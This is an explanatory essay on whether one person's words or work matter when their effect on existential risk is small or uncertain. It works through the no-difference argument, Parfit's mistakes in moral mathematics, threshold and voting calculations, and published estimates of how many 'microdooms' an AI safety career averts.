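# Does It Matter What One Person Says or Works On When the Effect on Existential Risk Is Small or Uncertain?

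## What the question asks

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), lists nuclear war, engineered diseases and badly programmed superintelligent machines among the possible causes. Governments and large companies can clearly affect some of these dangers, but it is much less obvious that a single citizen, researcher or engineer can. Many people who take the danger seriously conclude that nothing they say or work on will change whether a catastrophe happens. If they are right, it may seem that they need not worry much about whether their words and work tend to raise or lower the risk.

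Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, met this attitude among colleagues. In an interview with Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He said people had accepted that the race to build more powerful AI was happening. They thought the best they could do was concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of the whole thing running out of control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) quoted the passage a month later in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon had asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

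This fatalism is only about stopping the race, since people who try to make their own work safe must believe that their care could do some good. But even if no single employee can stop the race, its outcome may still be open. People who say "it's happening anyway" confuse being unable to stop the race with its outcome being settled.

### The no-difference argument

Philosophers know the reasoning behind the excuse as the no-difference argument. In its bare form it has two premises and a conclusion:

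1. My act will not change the outcome.
2. Only acts that change outcomes matter morally.
3. So my act does not matter morally.

In *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, Tiefensee (2019) describes three ordinary people who use this argument. Charles drives an old gas guzzler for pleasure and reasons that the climate will be the same whether he drives or not. Elizabeth gives nothing to relief charities because she thinks her small donation would make no noticeable difference to world poverty. Philip wants the dangerous candidate to lose but stays at home because he thinks one vote will not settle the election. Tiefensee words the second premise more carefully than the bare version. On this wording, if an act makes no difference to some effect, then that effect provides no moral reason to refrain from the act. There may still be other reasons to refrain. For example, an engineer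 who cannot affect the chance of catastrophe would still be bound by a promise to report safety problems. The argument also covers only moral reasons, not whether driving is in Charles's own interest.

Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* why the argument is worst for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. He imagines a village that lives off a small lake. If each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the fish can reproduce indefinitely, and one fish more or less would not affect the stock. If several dozen people each take one extra, the stock crashes and everyone suffers. Each of them can then say, apparently truthfully, that the stock would have crashed without their extra fish. The harm consists entirely of bad results, which are what consequentialists care about, yet they seem unable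 to find anyone who did wrong.

Kagan rejects the first premise, because he thinks that in such cases it only appears that no individual act makes a difference. Tiefensee accepts the first premise for Charles and the climate but disputes the second. Someone could also accept the conclusion and assign the responsibility to governments. Tiefensee replies that a government can make the same argument, since one country's laws will not stop climate change either. Similarly, in AI, Bengio describes American companies that each think they must beat the others, and a wider argument that the United States must beat China. An employee who leaves the matter to the company or the country may find people there already using the same excuse.

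The first premise, "My act will not change the outcome", can mean that it certainly will not, or that it almost certainly will not. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, separates the two with an imaginary machine that causes one victim discomfort. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and every raised hand turns the machine up by one level. The victim cannot tell any level from the next, yet level one thousand is horrible. The argument here assumes that one more hand is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off, whatever the others do. Elga distinguishes this from what philosophers call inefficacy arguments, which grant that an act might make a difference but hold that the chance is too small to count. Hardly anyone who works on a dangerous technology, or talks about one in public, could be certain that their conduct will have no effect. So when people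 apply the excuse to existential risk, they are nearly always arguing from small chances, even if they phrase it as a certainty.

Three questions need separate answers. Is one person's effect negligible? Does a small effect, or one of unknown size or direction, give that person any reason to act? Is that reason strong enough to create a duty? Someone can consistently think that the effect is tiny but still counts for something, or that it is substantial but nobody has to give up a career over it.

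### Baseline risk and personal difference

The probability of a catastrophe does not settle how much one person can affect it, though people often argue as if it did. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates the mistake with a story. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which someone uses the promise of an enormous prize to get you to pay for a minuscule chance of it, and "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger can do it, so you object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell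 is 50%.

Nobody would find that a good reason to pay. The 50% is the *baseline risk*, the chance that the disaster happens at all, whatever one person does. The decision about the wallet depends on the *personal difference*, the amount by which one person's act changes that chance:

personal difference = (chance of catastrophe if I do not act) − (chance of catastrophe if I act)

A positive number means that the act lowers the risk. Suppose the stranger's offer is genuine with probability *q*. The chance of hell is 1/2 without payment and 1/2 × (1 − *q*) with it, so the personal difference is *q*/2. If the coin were biased so that tails came up 90% of the time, the difference would be 0.9*q*, less than twice as much. The baseline risk limits the difference, since nobody can lower a risk below zero. Within that limit, the difference depends mostly on *q*, which could be one in ten or one in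 a trillion.

A high baseline is more relevant to what a government should do. We can fairly safely assume that a whole society could do something about a large risk from its own technology, but assuming the same of one person needs a separate argument. Thornley thinks there is such an argument for AI, because the situation is still fluid and most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a reason to think *q* is nowhere near one in a bajillion, though it doesn't yet give us an estimate.

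### Describing what one act does

The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone smells gas in a stairwell and knocks on the neighbours' doors. There is one chance in 200 that the leak would otherwise have killed four people, and one in 2,000 that somebody hurrying down the stairs falls and dies. The expected effect is 4/200 − 1/2,000, or 0.0195 lives saved. By far the most likely result is that nothing happens, but few people would call the knocking pointless. The same arithmetic gives a less intuitive result in the alley. If ten bajillion people are waiting on the coin, handing the stranger a wallet saves five of them from hell in expectation. Most of us would still refuse. So agreeing that expected effects matter in the stairwell does not by itself settle how to treat much smaller chances of much larger benefits.

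In a *threshold case*, the outcome changes only when enough people have acted. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003, the Polish translation of a 1975 English paper) uses elections as the example. If one of two candidates has 1,000 votes, then 999 votes for the other is a complete defeat and 1,001 a complete victory. An act is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different without it. Tiefensee imagines 100 voters choosing between Smith and Jones, with Smith ahead by 50 votes to 49 before the last ballot. That ballot is pivotal because a vote for Smith wins him the election and a vote for Jones leaves a tie. It would change nothing if Smith already had 70 votes, or only 20. Glover adds that voters who knew exactly how everyone else would vote would have no reason to turn out, side effects apart, unless their own vote would be pivotal. Real voters don't know this,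 and the case for voting gets stronger as the result becomes less certain.

Glover contrasts this with harms that come by degrees. During a power shortage, one household's electric heater might prolong the blackout for the whole community by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice the difference, but there is no threshold, so each heater adds its own hundredth. Extinction is all or nothing, but much of what makes it more or less likely, such as funding, public opinion and the number of skilled people on a project, shifts a little at a time.

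*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Someone who turns down a job at a supermarket checkout hardly changes how many groceries the shop sells, because the next applicant gets the job. Glover's harder example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons, agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, and says, correctly, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Glover argues that this settles less than it seems to. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what colleagues think of weapons work, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admits that these side effects can also favour taking the job, for instance when the scientist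 is obscure, has a large family to support and has little hope of finding other work.

According to CTech, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but trust nobody else to behave responsibly, and conclude that they must do the job themselves despite the danger. This reasoning is easily confused with the excuse that one person's choice makes no difference. But staying changes little if an equally careful person would fill the post, so anyone who stays because a replacement would be worse is claiming to make a personal difference. That claim needs evidence as much as a resigner's hope of slowing the race does.

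The last complication is *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an act raises or lowers the risk. A public warning about a dangerous technology, for example, could slow its builders down or attract new ones. This is a different problem from having a small effect. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of helping and no chance of doing harm has a positive expected effect, but one with a large effect in an unknown direction may have an expected effect of about zero. In that case, it may be useful to find out more before acting.

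### Reasons, duties and good deeds

A *reason* is anything that counts in favour of an act, and other reasons can outweigh it. A *duty* is stronger, because someone who fails in a duty without an excuse does wrong, and others may fairly blame them. People also have reason to do some good deeds that go beyond duty, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They deserve praise for doing these but no blame for not doing them.

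A lot of the despair about individual action comes from overlooking actions that are good but not obligatory. In *How to Make Tough Choices in a Morally Exhausting World*, the bioethicist Travis Rieder (2024) describes two temptations for people facing problems far too big for them. One is purity, the demand to withdraw from every harmful system, which Rieder thinks is impossible for anyone living in a modern society. The other is nihilism, the thought that since nobody can meet that demand, nothing they do matters. Rieder replies that this doesn't follow, because it can be good to take a smaller part in a bad system even when nobody is obligated to leave it. He calls this attitude an ethic of conscientiousness. Applied to existential risk, *conscientiousness about influence* means working out carefully whether one's speech and work raise or lower the risk, and acting on the result. It is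 compatible with many different careers, and with honestly concluding that one's influence is slight.

A duty to help also differs from a duty not to contribute. Elizabeth gives nothing to charity and so fails to relieve a harm she did not cause, while Charles adds exhaust to the air. Many people judge Charles more strictly even if both effects are equally small, partly because he can comply just by stopping, whereas there is always another charity for Elizabeth to support. Someone who takes a job building a dangerous project differs in the same way from someone who never speaks up about it. People disagree about how much this difference matters. Kagan notes that a consequentialist compares how the world would have gone under each choice and has no special interest in whether a person causes an event or merely allows it. For a consequentialist, staying silent and taking the job are equally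 bad if they raise the risk by the same amount. Others would hold the builder to a stricter standard.

### What is unusual about existential risk

The stock examples in this debate come from ordinary life, where people get feedback. After an election, officials count the votes and everyone learns whether the margin was one vote. A village that fishes a lake can see its catch decline and, if it survives a bad year, set a lower limit.

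An existential catastrophe can happen at most once. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work here, because we could not learn from the error, and that habits and institutions shaped by wars, epidemics and accidents may serve us badly. We can study milder versions of some dangers, such as smaller asteroid impacts, but most of the serious ones have no precedent. Bostrom also noted that betting on human extinction would be foolish, since nobody could collect the winnings.

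This makes one person's effect unusually hard to observe. If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to work out whose acts contributed. If it never happens, people cannot rerun history to learn whether it was ever close or which of many efforts prevented it. The engineer who quit and the colleague who stayed might both always believe that they had helped, and neither would find out if they were wrong.

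People have to judge their acts by what they could reasonably believe at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which later physics showed was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew then, there was some probability of disaster. By that standard, a physicist who insisted on checking the calculation before the test was right to do so, even though the danger turned out not to be real.

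## When small contributions add up to a large effect

If people have to judge their acts by what they could reasonably believe, they need a way to estimate their own part in an outcome that depends on thousands of other people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that they usually estimate it badly and listed five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics.

### Parfit's five mistakes

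One mistake is to measure one person's contribution by dividing the total effect by the number of people involved. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with the water rising, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that brings them out. Four volunteers are already on their way. You could join them, or go somewhere else and save ten people by yourself. If you join, five people save a hundred miners, which is twenty lives each. Twenty is more than ten, so by this reckoning you should join. But the other four would have raised the lift without you, so the ten people would die needlessly.

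Parfit then changes the numbers so that dividing leads to the opposite mistake. Only three volunteers are available besides you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share at the mine is twenty-five lives, but if you leave, all hundred miners die. In both cases, the right method is to compare what happens if you join the miners' rescue with what happens if you don't. This is the personal difference, counted in lives instead of probabilities.

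In 1984 Parfit also argued that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither made him die any earlier, given what the other did. Yet it would be absurd to acquit them both. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit, 1988), opens with his admission that the mistake was his own. A man who shoots without knowing about the other gunman has every reason to believe that he is shortening a life, and this is enough to condemn him. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. That leaves the awkward case of two men who never agreed on anything but are each certain that the other will fire. There Parfit could say only that their motives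 might deserve blame.

People also go wrong by treating very small chances as zero. Parfit asks us to imagine nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose a country has 100 reactors with 1,000 critical components each, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Each engineer would be right that a given component will almost certainly be fine today. But there are 100,000 such chances every day, and over ten days the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Parfit concluded that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high or when people take the same chance very many times. It is harder to say whether this extends to chances as remote as the stranger's offer in the dark alley, which a later section discusses.

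The last two mistakes are to ignore effects on a great many people because each effect is trivial, or because it is too small for anyone to notice. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Each delay is trivial, but together they add up to more than half an hour, which may well be more time than the driver saved.

Parfit's best-known example is the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns up the current on that victim in a thousand tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand victims by one step. The victims end the day in the same agony as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Elga's thousand raised hands are a version of this example with one victim.

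The reorganisation clearly didn't make the torturers innocent, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. One explanation is that pain can get worse by less than the victim can notice. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which adds up to as much as he inflicted before. The other explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Parfit relied on the group explanation in 1984 because he thought it less controversial, but in 1988 he relied on the effects of each act. In his later argument, a torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and is allowed to press the button. The machines are already running at half strength. The uncle says lightning caused this, but he may be lying, and five hundred colleagues may have come in to work. Parfit couldn't see how the cause would matter, since the victims feel the same either way.

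### Kagan's trigger argument

Kagan thinks single acts can explain all such cases, because some act in the series triggers a real change. His example is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms and orders another crate of 25 only when about 25 have sold. Most customers therefore have no effect on the farm, but the one who triggers an order condemns 25 more chickens.

Let the harm come in lumps, with one lump for every T acts. If each lump is as large as T acts' worth of harm, its size is T × h, where h is the harm per act on average. Someone who has no idea where the count currently stands has a 1-in-T chance of triggering a lump:

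expected harm of one act = (1/T) × (T × h) = h

T cancels out because when a purchase is less likely to change supply, the change it would cause is proportionally larger. Buying one chicken therefore harms one chicken in expectation, and the customer doesn't need to know whether the butcher orders 25 at a time or the farm adjusts by the thousand.

Kagan adds that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying one. If 67 people buy, the butcher orders two crates, the same as for 66, so no single customer made a difference. This is true even of the fiftieth customer, whose purchase set off the second order, because the next customer would have set it off instead. But a customer who knows nothing about the total still has a 1-in-25 chance of making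 a difference, since that is the chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25.

Kagan admits that the argument depends on buyers not knowing whether their purchase will trigger a new order. He imagines knowing for certain that orders go out only at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. His purchase would be the 67th, so it would harm no chicken, and he accepts that a consequentialist could object to it only because of its influence on other people.

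Kagan argues that the case of the harmless torturers must contain triggers, even though it seems to have none. If the victim is asked at every setting, "Are you in pain?", the answer is no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on. The answer must therefore change at some setting, and the victim must feel a difference there. According to Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Julia Nefsky objected in a reply the same year that the answer might change because of something other than the feeling, such as damage to the body, and that two states could feel different without one being worse. She also charged Kagan with dismissing the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. The harm need not be a feeling, either. When a committee divides a large supply of clean water between two poor communities, a few more drops for one of them don't seem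 to make the division less fair.

Hedden thinks these objections defeat Kagan's proof but not his conclusion, which can be reached without the victim's answers. "Exactly as painful as" is transitive, like "exactly as tall as", so if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before it, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as having the machine off. It plainly isn't, so at least one step makes a difference to the pain, even if the victim could never say which. The same reasoning applies to "exactly as fair as". This seems right to me for any scale on which we can rank all the outcomes, however coarsely we perceive it, including the pain in the original torture machine case.

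Hedden concedes that his argument has a gap when outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal. For example, one switch might change a burning pain into a slightly stronger throbbing pain, and the next might change that into a burning pain that is stronger still. No single switch then makes things definitely worse, although a thousand of them clearly do. Hedden can still object to flipping a switch if you have no idea how many other people will flip theirs.

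### A single threshold

The butcher places orders repeatedly, but many important outcomes have only one threshold. Suppose N people could each do something, and a harm of size H happens if at least K of them do it. Your act makes the difference only if exactly K − 1 others act. If K is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N, the chance of this is 1/N, because however many others act, exactly one value of K makes your act the one that crosses the threshold. The expected harm from your act is therefore H/N, an equal share of the total.

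Hedden's calculation gives the same answer without any threshold. Write V(j) for the value of the outcome when j people act, and suppose that every number of other people, from 0 to N − 1, is equally likely. The expected effect of your joining in is

(1/N) × [(V(1) − V(0)) + (V(2) − V(1)) + … + (V(N) − V(N − 1))] = [V(N) − V(0)] / N

The intermediate outcomes cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the harm arrives smoothly, in lumps or all at once. Only the first and last outcomes remain to compare, which is also why Hedden can condemn the switches that alternate between two kinds of pain.

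Both results depend on the assumption that the possibilities are equally likely. People usually know something about what others will do, and even a little knowledge can change the answer enormously.

### One vote among ten million

An election shows how much. Suppose ten million other people vote, and your forecast of one candidate's share is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or 200,000 votes. The probability of an exact tie is the height of the curve at its centre:

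1 / (200,000 × √(2π)) ≈ 1 in 500,000

If the forecast is instead centred on 60%, a tie is five standard deviations away. This multiplies the probability by e^(−12.5), or about four in a million, which brings it to roughly 7 in a trillion. If you are 90% confident in that forecast but think there is a 10% chance that the contest is close, the probability is about a tenth of 1 in 500,000, or 1 in 5 million. The 60% forecast adds a negligible amount to this.

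| What you believe about the other votes | Chance that your vote decides |
|---|---|
| Every possible total is equally likely | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected share 50%, standard deviation 2 points | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected share 60%, standard deviation 2 points | about 7 in a trillion |
| 90% confidence in the 60% forecast, 10% that the contest is close | about 1 in 5 million |

The chance is twenty times 1/N in a close race and less than one ten-thousandth of 1/N in a sure landslide. In the last row, nearly all of the chance comes from the possibility that the forecast is wrong. Someone who expects a landslide should therefore spend less time estimating the exact margin and more time finding out how often such forecasts turn out wrong.

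Whether such chances justify the trip to the polling station depends on the stakes. Parfit took one in a hundred million as the chance for a voter in a large, marginal American state and multiplied it by the benefit to 200 million Americans. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, makes the calculation more careful. A decisive vote only turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie, so it is worth half the difference between the candidates. If b is the average benefit per citizen of electing the better one, N the number of citizens, d the chance of being decisive and c the cost of voting, then voting is worthwhile when

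½ × b × N × d > c

So voting is worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone equally if b is more than twice c and d is at least 1/N. Barnett describes a candidate who would spend federal revenue 5% more efficiently, which he values at $500 per citizen. If the ten million voters in the earlier example were the whole country, a vote in the close race would be worth $5,000 to the public. In the certain landslide it would be worth about two cents, and with the 10% doubt it would be worth $500.

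Philosophers who think voting is futile often cite a calculation by Jason Brennan. It assumes that a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion and that each of about 122 million voters has a 50.5% chance of supporting the candidate, which gives one more vote an expected value of $4.77 × 10^−2650. This number is absurdly small because the model treats voters as independent coins whose bias we know exactly. The vote share then has a standard deviation of less than 0.005 percentage points, which is far more precise than any pollster's knowledge of an electorate, and a tie is about 110 standard deviations from the expected share.

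Barnett argues that d is at least 1/N whenever both candidates have at least a 10% chance of winning, given two modest assumptions about the spread of possible results. To see roughly why, suppose ten million people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, would get no more than 60% of the vote, and is less likely to win by a lot than by a little. That 10% is spread over a million possible winning totals, and the closest results are the most likely, so the chance of a tie is at least one in ten million. *Casting the Decisive Vote*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, also gives a lower bound that depends only on the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning.

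A published reply, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accepts that Barnett has refuted the blanket claim that voting is futile, but argues that he accepts one key premise too quickly. The assumption about margins can fail. If the underdog's 10% is really the chance of a scandal that would give him a twenty-point win, a tie is still very unlikely. In American presidential elections, as *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out, a vote can decide a state whose electors turn out not to be needed. The chance of an upset may also be far below 10% in many states.

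### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that Kagan's customers are more like voters in a landslide. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. For a purchase to add one shirt in expectation, its chance of triggering this increase of 5,000 would have to be 1 in 5,000, but the actual chance is far lower. If sales vary around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, one more purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt in expectation.

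Budolfson argues that, in general, a gap between the current situation and the threshold acts as a buffer. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that expires and becomes dog food, and this surplus can absorb the loss of one customer. He adds that ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their budget allows and take whatever price they get, so even if one purchase did move the price by a cent, it would hardly change the size of a herd. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky later used this argument against appeals to expected value in general.

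Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them, and that a rarer trigger usually sets off a bigger change. Lower profits this year may also lead some ranchers to switch to sheep next year, or keep new ranchers from starting. The T-shirt case works because we know Richard's sales and his cut-off, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts know the equivalent numbers for the world's chickens. An expected effect well below the average can still be big enough to matter. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase that adds only a hundredth of a chicken does at least as much harm as good.

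I would divide the cases

 by how much the person acting can know. Budolfson is right about Richard's shirts and about an election that everyone has good reason to expect to be a landslide. Barnett is right about close elections, and about many that merely look uneven. The chickens go mostly to Hedden, because thousands of independent producers respond to demand over many years and no customer can tell where the next threshold lies.

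Budolfson's other main example counts against his argument. He claims that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce, because the change is too small for the producers to measure. But apart from a little storage, the stations have to generate what their customers use plus what the lines lose. Operators therefore respond to the total, which includes each household's use, even if they can't detect a change in one home.

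Hedden allows an exception for cases where people deliberately set a threshold far from the expected demand, and this exception matters for dangerous technologies. Richard might print enough copies that he never runs out, just as an engineer adds a safety margin to a bridge. Where such margins are real and well maintained, one more careful act probably has less than an equal share of the total effect, even if the person acting doesn't know how wide the margin is.

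### Average and marginal effect

A group's average effect is its total effect divided by its number of members, and its marginal effect is what one more member adds. The two are equal when each member adds the same amount. In one of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men in the desert, and every pint gives each man the same extra drop. Once the cart is full, another pint spills, so the marginal effect is zero while the average is still high. Between these extremes, each addition may do a little less than the one before.

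One person's marginal effect can be much smaller than the average effect per person. Suppose ten physicists independently check the calculations before a bomb test, and each has an even chance of catching a fatal error if there is one. Together they would miss it only once in 1,024 times, so on average each reduces the chance of missing it by nearly 10 percentage points. Without one of them, that chance would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. The marginal effect is therefore about a tenth of a percentage point, roughly a hundredth of the average. On a careless project where only one physicist checks the calculations, that physicist would cut the chance of missing the error from 100% to 50%.

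If we add up the difference each of the ten made, we get about 1%, although together they removed nearly all of the danger. In the mine example, the sum can also be too high. When exactly four rescuers are available, all hundred miners would die if any one rescuer were missing, so each rescuer made a difference of 100 lives and the sum is 400. When five stand on the platform, no single rescuer made a difference, so the sum is zero.

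This is not a contradiction, because each comparison removes one person and keeps everyone else in place. Adding the comparisons together can therefore count the same joint effect several times or not at all. To get a sum that matches the total, we would have to add people one at a time. The first physicist then removes half the danger, the second a quarter, and so on down to the tenth. But each person's contribution then depends on the arbitrary order in which we add them. "We achieved this together" and "it would have happened without me" can both be true, and only the second bears directly on what one more person would add. Estimates of an actual career's effect, like those from the models in the next section, have to start from that marginal contribution.

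### When the outcome hangs in the balance

When a catastrophe has a single threshold, one person's effect on the risk is roughly the probability that people's efforts can change the outcome, multiplied by the probability that, if they can, that person's contribution is decisive. Suppose 10,000 people work on making a technology safe. There is a 40% chance that it is harmless whatever they do, and a 40% chance that it kills everyone whatever they do. In the remaining 20% of cases, humanity survives if enough of them work carefully, and the number needed is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000. One more careful worker then lowers the risk by 0.2/10,000, or 1 in 50,000.

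If the first two probabilities are instead 49.5% each, the chance that the outcome is in play is only 1%, and the worker's effect falls to one in a million. The baseline risk is still 50% in both versions if survival is as likely as not when the outcome is in play. The second version resembles the underdog who will either lose badly or win by twenty points. A 50% risk of disaster may mean that the outcome is finely balanced, or only that it is already settled and we don't know which way.

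The fatalist's best argument is that the future is settled. If everyone else is certain to bring about the harm regardless, then joining an effort to prevent it achieves nothing, and *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) calls it sensible for a moral theory to excuse people in that case. But such certainty is hard to justify for an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody knows where its thresholds lie and there are no past cases to consult. Assuming that a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere isn't justified either, since not knowing where it lies is no evidence that it lies within reach.

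Suppose one careful worker would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 if the outcome were definitely still undecided. Someone who is 90% sure that the outcome is already settled should still expect to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. They would have to be 99.99% sure for the expected reduction to fall to 1 in 100 million.

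## Models of one person's effect on existential risk

The probabilities in those last examples are invented. Since 2022, a few people have tried to estimate realistic ones for a career in AI safety research, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from causing disasters. Their estimates are easiest to compare in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so a career that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.999% averts ten of them.

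The models' estimates range from about 0.01 to nearly 300 microdooms. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the models show which guesses affect the estimates.

### Sharing out the effect of a whole field

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, knew of only one earlier calculation, which Jordan Taylor published in 2022. It starts from the effect of everyone in the field and divides:

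effect of one person = (chance of an AI disaster if safety work doesn't prevent it) × (chance that safety work prevents it) ÷ (number of people doing the work)

Taylor set the second probability at 10% in the scenarios where safety work seemed likely to matter. If, for illustration, the first probability is 20% and the field has 1,000 people, each person averts 20 microdooms. Taylor also repeated the calculation for many different views about AI. The work looked very valuable except under views that combined several confident beliefs, such as that the field would have plenty of staff, that its research was very unlikely to help, and that humanity would soon die out anyway.

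Dividing in this way gives the average effect per person, not the marginal effect of adding one more. After a reader pointed this out, Taylor added a correction in which each new person contributes a little less than the one before. Users set the rate of decline by estimating how much of the benefit would remain if the field were half its size. If half the people would still achieve 80% of the benefit, one more person adds about 18% of the average, which reduces the 20 microdooms in the illustration to fewer than four.

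### Three models from 2023

A set of simple models from 2023 started with a field of 350 people and a risk of more than 20%. In one of them, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the size of the field. Let D be the total reduction in risk that a field of ideal size N would achieve. The reduction from n people is then

R(n) = D × ln(n + 1) / ln(N + 1)

With D at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000 people, the 351st person adds

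0.2 × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001) ≈ 0.000049

or 49 microdooms. This figure is now history, because the field has grown. Hazem cites a 2025 count of about 1,100 people, roughly 600 of them in technical work, and the same formula then gives 16 microdooms for one more. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April 2026, puts the number at around 2,000, which brings the answer down to 9.

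The estimate depends much less on the ideal size than on D and the assumption that the benefit is logarithmic from the first person. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 people to 10 million only lowers the original estimate from 49 microdooms to 35. On this logarithmic curve, a single researcher working alone cuts the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the first 350 people together cut it by about ten. Any doubt that safety research had already removed ten points of risk by 2023 is therefore also a reason to doubt the estimate of 49 microdooms.

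A linear model avoids this problem. It assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by ten percentage points and that each newcomer contributes the same amount, about 10 microdooms. But it is hard to believe that the 9,999th person would help as much as the 351st if people tend to do the most useful work first.

The remaining model allows for differences in ability. It assumes that the existing 350 people have lowered the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, and the mean is 286. Even a researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is below the mean.

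The mean is the better estimate for newcomers who have no idea how good they will be, because they have some chance of joining the few who do most of the work. For people who have spent several years in the field and found that they are typical, something closer to the median is better. The mean still works for newcomers if only 200 of 2,000 researchers are doing anything useful. Each of the 200 then has ten times the average effect, so an entrant with a one-in-ten chance of joining them still has the average expected effect.

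However, the 286 is ten percentage points divided by 350 people, so it is an average effect, like the uncorrected figure in Taylor's method. The skew only affects how much of the ten points each researcher accounts for. A newcomer is also unlikely to be a random draw from the field, since employers would probably have hired the most promising people anyway.

### A deliberately sceptical estimate

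Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and starting a business in order to give the profits away. The aim was to find a floor, so most of the inputs were meant to be pessimistic. The calculation multiplies four things:

- the chance of an AI catastrophe, set at 0.75%
- the share of that risk that disappears each time the total amount of safety research doubles, set at 5%
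- the fraction of a doubling that one person supplies
- the part of that person's work that nobody else would have done, set at 30%

The third input takes the most work. Hazem assumed that a student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before AI matches human abilities across the board, after which a career in safety no longer makes a difference. Beginners also produce less than experienced researchers. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers turned out 15% of the publications, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem used this weight for the first two years and 0.7 for the rest, so the career counts as 1.7 years of average research. The field's total is roughly 15,000 such years. One career therefore supplies

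log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) ≈ 0.00016 of a doubling

and the whole chain gives

0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00000002

That is roughly 2 in 100 million, or about 0.02 microdooms.

The first input, 0.75%, was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group replied that its published estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that the 2026 forecast cited for the arrival of human-level AI did not exist. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. In a correction added in May 2026, Hazem warned that other figures were likely to be wrong and endorsed the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The post also converts its result into charitable donations, but the dollar totals do not follow from its stated inputs and are best ignored.

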